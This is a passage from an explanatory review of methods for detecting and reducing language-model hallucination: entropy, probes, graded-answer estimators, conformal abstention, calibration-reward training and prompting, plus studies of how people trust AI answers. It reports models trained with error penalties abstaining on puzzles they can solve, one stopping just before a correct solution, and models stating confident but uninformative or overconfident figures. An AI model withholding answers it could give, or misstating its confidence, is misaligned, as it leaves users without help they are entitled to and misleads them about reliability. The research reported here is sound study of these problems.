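Suppose a model says in all ten answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they say it doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood.

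Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, which they defined as errors where 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low score follows almost by definition, since errors chosen for never varying will have almost no entropy, while some right answers do vary. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may increasingly be ones that sampling can't detect.

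A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it may not share them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore passed one model's answer to another and looked for signs of error in the second model's internal activity.

### Probes

The tool they used for this is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The activity at one layer and one token is a list of numbers, u. A probe learns one weight for each number and turns the weighted sum into a probability of error:

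p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·u)).

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read this activity before the model answers from probes that read it afterward. The first kind would let a system search or abstain without generating an answer first. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe of this kind predicted from the prompt alone whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length by itself.

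More elaborate probes seem to add little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that plain logistic regression scored 0.95 and matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat sampling methods, scoring at least 0.90 on questions about common misconceptions and at least 0.997 on the HaluEval set. The near-perfect score on HaluEval probably means that the set is unusually easy.

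Probes are least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues trained one as a comparison, and it got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings by Orgad and colleagues, whose probes carried over between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed between different ones. Probes are also weaker on self-consistent errors, though less so than entropy. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, and adding the second model raised them to 0.81 to 0.93.

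Few users can inspect the internals of a commercial model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has an open "observer" model read the finished answer, then probes the observer. This requires one pass through a model of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Estimators trained on graded answers

Pinocchio is a small open model that reads a question and a response and estimates the probability that the response is correct. It doesn't need access to the answering model's internal activity. Hayes and colleagues trained it on 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence on the same responses.

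Hayes and colleagues found that Pinocchio tended to rank right responses above wrong ones even on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. They tested this because an estimator could score well on a mixture of benchmarks just by recognising which questions are hard. Pinocchio doesn't rely much on hedging either, since removing every "maybe" and "I think" hardly changed the result. But its AUROC of 0.86 depends on labels for the benchmark each question comes from and the model that answered it. Without those labels the AUROC is 0.81, which is the fairer figure for everyday use, where questions don't come from a benchmark.

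Pinocchio also ranked answers well for 13 models it had not trained on, including GPT-6 Astra, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Its probabilities carried over less well, with an ECE of 0.26 on four unfamiliar open models, about as bad as raw stated confidence. Recalibrating with 100 graded answers reduced the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08. Pinocchio's training data is all in English, and it reads only the first 800 characters of a response, so it would miss any later error.

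A less demanding option is to combine scores that already exist. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, fed token probabilities, agreement scores and stated confidence into simple classifiers. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and in 23 of 28 when the questions came from a different dataset in the same field. As few as 100 graded answers were enough to see a gain. The gains were often small, such as from 0.87 to 0.89 on code by Gemini 2.5 Flash. But no single score was best everywhere, so combining them saves the user from guessing which one to use.

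### Long answers

A long answer can be mostly right and contain one dangerous error, which a single score for the whole text would hide. Methods for long answers therefore split the text into separate claims and score each one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways to do this. One of the simplest did as well as or better than the rest: sample more full answers to the same prompt, and measure how strongly each of them supports the claim. For a claim s and m sampled answers y₁ to y_m,

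score(s) = (1/m) × Σ P(yⱼ implies s).

Splitting the text into claims generally worked better than splitting it into sentences. Dropping the low-scoring claims and rewriting the answer from the rest also made it more accurate.

In the tests by Chauhan and colleagues, answers about rivers and edible mushrooms averaged about 32 claims, so comparing each claim with ten extra samples takes about 320 comparisons per answer. The scores were also less accurate than on short answers. For GPT-4o's claims about rivers, the best combination of scores had an AUROC of only 0.71. This may be partly because one invented fact leads to others. *IUQ* (2026) found that models fabricate details to stay consistent with what they have already written, so a false detail can fit the rest of the answer perfectly.

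### Choosing a cut-off

Someone has to choose a cut-off score below which the system abstains. The usual way is to grade the system's answers to a set of questions that weren't used to build the score, then try different cut-offs on them. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 such questions.

| Cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
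| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 176 | 80% | 22% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 90 | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 36 | 40% | 9% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. Risk falls as coverage shrinks if the score is useful, and stays at 30% if it is useless. The best cut-off depends on the error penalty, L. At L = 3, a cut-off of 0.8 gives the most points, 364 − 3 × 36 = 256. At L = 9, that cut-off gives 40 points, and 0.9 is better with 120.

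Terven and colleagues tested this procedure on 2,000 trivia questions. They required a probability of being right above 0.65 in one run and above 0.85 in another, and averaged the results. Besides P(True), they tested a selector, a version of Qwen3-14B they had trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. The last column uses their scale, on which a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t.

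| Score | Coverage | Selective risk | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), as it comes | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Recalibration alone turned a loss into a gain, because the raw score was overconfident and let through far too many answers. The selector also improved the ranking, from an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, so it could answer more questions with fewer errors.

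### What conformal abstention guarantees

A cut-off that looks safe on graded questions may have been lucky. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues correct for this with conformal abstention, which takes its method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives error guarantees without assuming anything about how good the model is. The user first sets a target α, such as 5%. With n graded questions, the rule picks the lowest cut-off λ for which

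(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where W(λ) is the number of graded questions that the system would answer wrongly at that cut-off. The added 1 treats the next question as if it were certain to go wrong. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.7 gives 91/1,001, or 9.1%, which is too high. A cut-off of 0.8 gives 37/1,001, or 3.7%, and passes.

The method guarantees that the chance of answering the next question wrongly is at most α. This chance is an average over possible sets of graded questions, so an unlucky set can still produce a cut-off that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give stricter guarantees that hold with high probability, but these make the model abstain more often.

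The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so the error rate among the answers a user sees can be higher. At the cut-off of 0.8, the system abstains on 60% of questions and answers 3.6% of all questions wrongly, which means 9% of the answers it gives are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that it is more useful to control the error rate among answers given, which seems right for anyone about to act on one.

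The guarantee holds even for a poor score, but the system may then have to abstain on every question. Suppose the score is agreement between samples, and the model gives the same wrong answer every time on 6% of questions. Those answers get the highest possible score, so any cut-off that lets some answers through will include them. The error rate therefore can't fall below 6%, and a system with a 5% target would never answer.

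All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the graded questions and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. In practice, the new question has to come from the same source as the graded ones. If a company chose its cut-off using questions about soybeans, the guarantee wouldn't cover Wu's question about sesame. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that when the mix of questions got harder, a single cut-off exceeded its error target in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate cut-offs for easy and hard questions kept errors at or near the target. But in another of the paper's tests, setting cut-offs by subject and difficulty reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%.

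The guarantee can fail if the model changes, even when the questions stay the same, as *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out. A company that changes how it runs a model would need to grade new answers and choose the cut-off again.

Terven and colleagues' selector had no conformal guarantee, but it had the same problem. When they moved it from trivia to the Google questions without recalibrating it, coverage fell from 30.9% to 9.5%, so it did abstain more often on the harder questions. But 43% of the answers it let through were still graded wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a system that always abstains. Part of this was due to strict grading, which rejected some correct answers because they were worded differently. After a partial human review, the average score was close to zero, still no better than always abstaining.

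## Training models to abstain or state their confidence

A score and a cut-off can stop a doubtful answer from reaching the user, but the model still guesses as often as before. Developers can instead train the model to abstain or to state a confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Fine-tuning on expressions of doubt

The simplest method is to put expressions of doubt into the training examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had three early open models answer a set of questions once and checked the answers against a key. They then fine-tuned each model on the same questions with the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Each trained model could then add these phrases to its answers to new questions, so a user could ignore the ones marked unsure.

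The method helped the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, the most. Its average precision on exam questions was 69, compared with 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. (Average precision is high when right answers rank above wrong ones, and 100 is perfect.) The gain was less than one point in the five other tests on familiar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of six tests on subjects left out of the training.

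These uneven results may mean that a model can learn when to produce the phrase without learning to judge its own knowledge. If it got most questions about minor rivers wrong, it may learn to say "I am unsure" about rivers, which doesn't help with other subjects. The labels are also crude, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question is labeled "I am sure". And because every example includes the correct answer, the training may teach the model the fact it is learning to doubt. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that asks each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This version generally ranked answers better, but a model that knew nine tenths of the material would still learn to doubt half of it.

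### A penalty in the reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need each question labeled with whether the model should be sure. The model tries several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To make abstention worthwhile, the developer can use the scoring rule with an error penalty as the reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds t. For t = 0.75, an answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The model doesn't have to state p, only to learn which kinds of attempt tend to lose points.

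In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of a model for each of several penalties. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
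| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and only about one right answer per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 19 right ones. This roughly matches the formula, because about 88% of the answers given up were right, which is above the 83% threshold for a penalty of 5 but below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 fits the formula less well, since it removed almost two right answers per hundred questions but only 0.2 wrong ones.

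The effect was stronger on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, a 1.7-billion-parameter model got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced this to 3% or less, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. However, responses had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and about 90% of the untrained model's attempts at hard puzzles reached it. The instructions told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within the limit, so it may partly have learned to abstain when it was running out of tokens rather than when it was unsure.

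### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained with a penalty of 3 suits users for whom an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good. Users for whom an error is even worse need a different model. If a model states its confidence instead, all these users can use the same model and apply their own thresholds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then

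c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², so the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is therefore q = p, the true probability, which earns p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 95% earns 0.43. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

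Both parts of the reward are necessary. If a model earned only the negative squared error, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, a risk Damani and colleagues point out in earlier methods. Nor does every measure of calibration work in place of the squared error. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest report is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

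At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so the absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0, would again be better.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had incomplete evidence. The table shows the results on new questions of the same kind.

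| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards seems to have stated about 100% confidence every time, because it was right on 63% of the questions and its ECE of 0.37 is exactly the gap between 63% and 100%. RLCR closed almost all of that gap and lost about one point of accuracy. It was less successful at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers was badly calibrated, but its AUROC of 0.72 was slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. In a second experiment, on mathematics, a separate classifier also ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared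 with 0.67.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was still 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

Ordinary training raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46 on unfamiliar subjects. On the HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate while remaining overconfident. Puri's statement in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration is therefore true only of the unfamiliar subjects.

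### One reward for every threshold

A developer might also try to serve all users with one model by stating the threshold in each question and rewarding the model accordingly. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), drawing thresholds at random between 0 and 1. The model hardly responded to the stated threshold. It abstained too often when errors carried no penalty and still gave wrong answers when the threshold was close to 1. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar result with stated penalties. Their single model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies, and the model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty.

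Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence q and averaged the reward over all thresholds. To do this, they rescaled the rewards to +1 for right, −1 for wrong and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision unchanged. The system answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. With c again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

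q(2c − 1) + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = 2qc − q²,

where the integral runs from q to 1. Since c is either 0 or 1, this equals c − (q − c)², the same reward as in RLCR. So the squared error, which can look like an arbitrary choice, is right for a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer with mostly cautious users could give more weight to high thresholds.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

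| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model was much better than the large ones at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper's headline comparison is a gain of 0.806 for a version of the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The gain measures how much each model's ratio of right to wrong answers improves when low-confidence answers are dropped, averaged over all thresholds. But GPT-5 started from a much higher ratio, and by these figures it was still the more reliable source, with about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.4 for the small model.

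### Abstaining directly or through a number

Answering only when a calibrated confidence passes a threshold should lead to the same decisions as training with a penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training an RLCR-style model on the same mathematics problems as the model trained to abstain. At a penalty of 1, the RLCR-style model scored only 1.5 points per hundred questions lower. At a penalty of 10, it scored 18.6 points lower. Both models gave wrong answers to fewer than 3% of the problems, but the RLCR-style model got 43% right and the other 63%.

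The likely reason is that the model's stated confidence was too coarse. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, whereas raising it from 0.83 to 0.91 cut coverage from 87% to 45%. The model probably gave the same few confidence values repeatedly, and an answer given at 90% confidence falls just below the 0.91 threshold. Training on finer distinctions near the top of the scale might help. The comparison also favors direct abstention in one respect, because that method used a separately trained model for each penalty, while the RLCR-style method used a single model for all of them.

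Training a separate selector may be easier than either method. The selector that Terven and colleagues built for Qwen3-14B beat every version of the model they trained with reinforcement learning. On trivia questions it averaged +0.042 points, compared with +0.009 for the best of four training recipes. The recipes were also unstable, since making the reward depend on the stated threshold, instead of using a fixed one, changed the average score by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019 in three otherwise similar runs.

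The comparison favors the selector, which learned from 2,000 questions with four answers each, while each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions. But the twelve runs took almost 24 hours and three selectors took less than two, so a selector is a good starting point for a developer with little computing power. Reinforcement learning still improved the model, which scored −0.141 when the researchers only stated the threshold in the prompt.

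### Prompting alone

Most users can't train a model but can change what they ask it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that abstaining would lose none. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On graduate-level science questions, some models responded to the penalty by abstaining more, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the slightly newer ones that Kalai and colleagues tested with open rubrics responded more.

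Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a more elaborate prompt. They asked the model for its confidence in each answer, stated the payoff for every outcome, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

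| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Wrong, as share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68.3% |
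| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% |

A plain request to admit ignorance worked about as well as I-CALM for Gemini, but it made Llama abstain on almost everything, while I-CALM did not. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to help prevent this, because GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% when the researchers left that request out.

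Zong and colleagues also report that I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better on average than the strongest alternative at the same coverage, but Llama accounts for most of that average. For GPT-5 mini, dropping the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM.

GPT-5 mini also didn't follow the arithmetic of the payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped it from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the payoff for abstaining to 40 points should have stopped it from answering at all, because even a right answer earns only 1. It still gave two thirds of the right answers it had. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a user shouldn't expect them to set a particular confidence threshold.

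### Too much abstention, or none

Training can also make a model give up on problems it can solve. In the study by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model trained without a penalty solved one logic puzzle every time. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts at the same puzzle. In one of those attempts, it followed the same reasoning as the successful model but stopped just before the solution.

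At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model stopped answering altogether. Further training can hardly undo this, because it compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses are abstentions, they all score zero and none is reinforced.

A model that always answers can also get stuck doing so. Terven and colleagues give a reward of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the threshold. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets five right. Each right answer's reward is then 0.43 above the average of the other seven, whether t is 0.65 or 0.85, because raising t lowers all eight rewards equally. The threshold can influence training only if the model abstains in at least one of the eight responses.

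A model can also abstain too often for only part of its training. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around training step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped at step 80 might have concluded that the method didn't work.

Asking again recovers some of the lost answers. The researchers gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%, so a user who keeps asking a cautious model for an answer undoes part of its training.

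### Unfamiliar subjects

Confidence training only partly carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The model's ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. In the mathematics experiment, adding a short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty lowered ECE on new subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone.

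On SimpleQA, a harder test, the small mathematics model of Wu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, so it had learned something about judging its answers that wasn't specific to mathematics. But it got only 6% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.46, which means its stated confidence averaged around 50%. Wu and colleagues describe this error as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but only Gemini's was similar, at 0.45. Grok's was clearly lower, at 0.31.

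### Right answers marked wrong

All these methods depend on a program to grade answers, and simple programs often grade them incorrectly. Terven and colleagues graded by matching answers to a list. When one of them reviewed a sample with ChatGPT's help, 40 of the 62 responses marked wrong were actually right. The sample wasn't random, so the overall rate of such errors may be much lower. In the mathematics tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the answer key only in notation, such as two ways of typesetting the same fraction.

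Such grading mistakes do more damage when errors carry a penalty. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on one kind of question, but the grader rejects 12% of its right answers. The model earns credit only about 84% of the time, so at a threshold of 85% it should learn to abstain on these questions, even though it answers them very well. A model trained with RLCR would learn to report about 84% confidence, which matches how often the grader gives credit but understates how often the model is right.

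Even the examples in these papers can have this problem. To show a model answering when it should have abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 working on a school mathematics problem. Adrien's salary was $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah's, and it rose by 40% over the next four years. The task is to find their combined salary after both had risen. The model wrote that the problem didn't give Lylah's increase, discussed abstaining because of the penalty, and then answered 99,076.92. They mark this as wrong. But if Lylah's salary also rose by 40%, the total is 1.4 × (40,000 + 40,000/1.3), which is the model's answer.

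### Confidence that carries no information

A model can also state its confidence on every answer without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. On BeyondAIME, Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.496). Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of several other leading 2025 models barely varied with their stated confidence.

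Asking for a confidence at every step of a solution can hide the same problem. When the researchers multiplied the step confidences to get one for the whole solution, ten steps at 80% each came out at 11%. That may be sensible for a solution that is probably wrong, but each step still looks fairly safe. Using the lowest step confidence instead encouraged the model to single out the weakest step and raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.74 to 0.79.

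Written reasons for doubt can be informative. MIT EECS reports that a classifier predicted errors better when it could read the model's analysis of its own uncertainty, especially if the classifier was small. But a reason can sound careful and still be irrelevant. In one solution printed by Wu and colleagues, the model lowered its confidence in the last step to 95% because the problem might allow infinitely distant points, then explained that the problem didn't allow them.

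### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, which includes being honest about uncertainty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organizes the company's guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. GPT-6 Astra was already abstaining more than its predecessor in September, so the new wording is unlikely to be the reason.

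Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be exceptionally helpful as well as honest. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that being calibrated is part of the document's idea of honesty. A separate set of notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, adds that the models should avoid "epistemic cowardice", which roughly means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble. The notes also quote Anthropic as saying that too much caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

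Asking a model to be calibrated doesn't specify how often it should abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 came out eight months after the constitution and still had a hallucination rate of 73% on AA-Omniscience.

### A best guess or silence

Zong and colleagues give an example in which guessing can be reasonable. Someone injured in an accident asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who only knows the law from television should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court can reasonably answer, especially if the deadline may be close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Without an answer, that person could lose the claim, while a guess would at least give them something to check with the court. Abstention also withholds many right answers. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have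 got right.

The argument for abstaining is that a guess helps only if its stated confidence is accurate and reaches whoever acts on the answer. A program that extracts the answer from a response may discard the confidence. Stated confidence is also least accurate on unfamiliar subjects, where users are least able to spot a mistake. Anyone who believed the small mathematics model's stated confidence of 50% on SimpleQA would have been better off with no answer.

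For most uses, a guess with a stated confidence seems the better default, provided the developer has checked that confidence on similar questions. A cautious user can ignore a low-confidence answer, whereas a user who is told "I don't know" has to ask again to get a guess. The exception is work where a wrong answer does many times more harm than a right one does good. In such work, filtering by coarse confidence values can discard a large share of the good answers, and the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained to abstain, with a high penalty for wrong answers, did considerably better.

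## Why people accept wrong answers without checking

A stated confidence level doesn't protect readers who ignore it, and most answers don't include one. Without one, readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right and whether it is worth checking.

### How a reader forms a belief

Suppose that, in someone's experience, an app is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. It now gives her a fluent, detailed answer. How much this should raise her confidence depends on whether right answers look like that more often than wrong ones do:

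new odds = old odds × (share of right answers that look like this) / (share of wrong answers that look like this).

When a person is talking, fluency is some evidence that they are right, because people who don't know a subject tend to hesitate or stay vague. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out 80% confident in an answer. If 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are fluent, a fluent answer should raise her confidence to 93%. But a language model writes almost everything fluently. If 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones are fluent, her confidence should rise only to 81%. She can become overconfident if she reads a chatbot's answer the way she would read a person's.

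People can also start with the wrong estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Wu, the sesame farmer, trusted his app because of its record, but a good record on common questions is only weak evidence that the app will answer an unusual one correctly.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people make this judgment. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the main comparison, the models wrote their explanations in their usual style. The table compares the AUROC of these estimates with that of the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

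| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities helped distinguish them. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The overestimate may differ in size in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right.

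In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some participants saw no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

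A model's explanation may not help, because the model can produce a reason to fit the tone it was told to use. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. It correctly chose velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as an unsure explanation for a low-confidence answer. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Across these experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33%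 of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Some participants worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen the questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but".

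| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |

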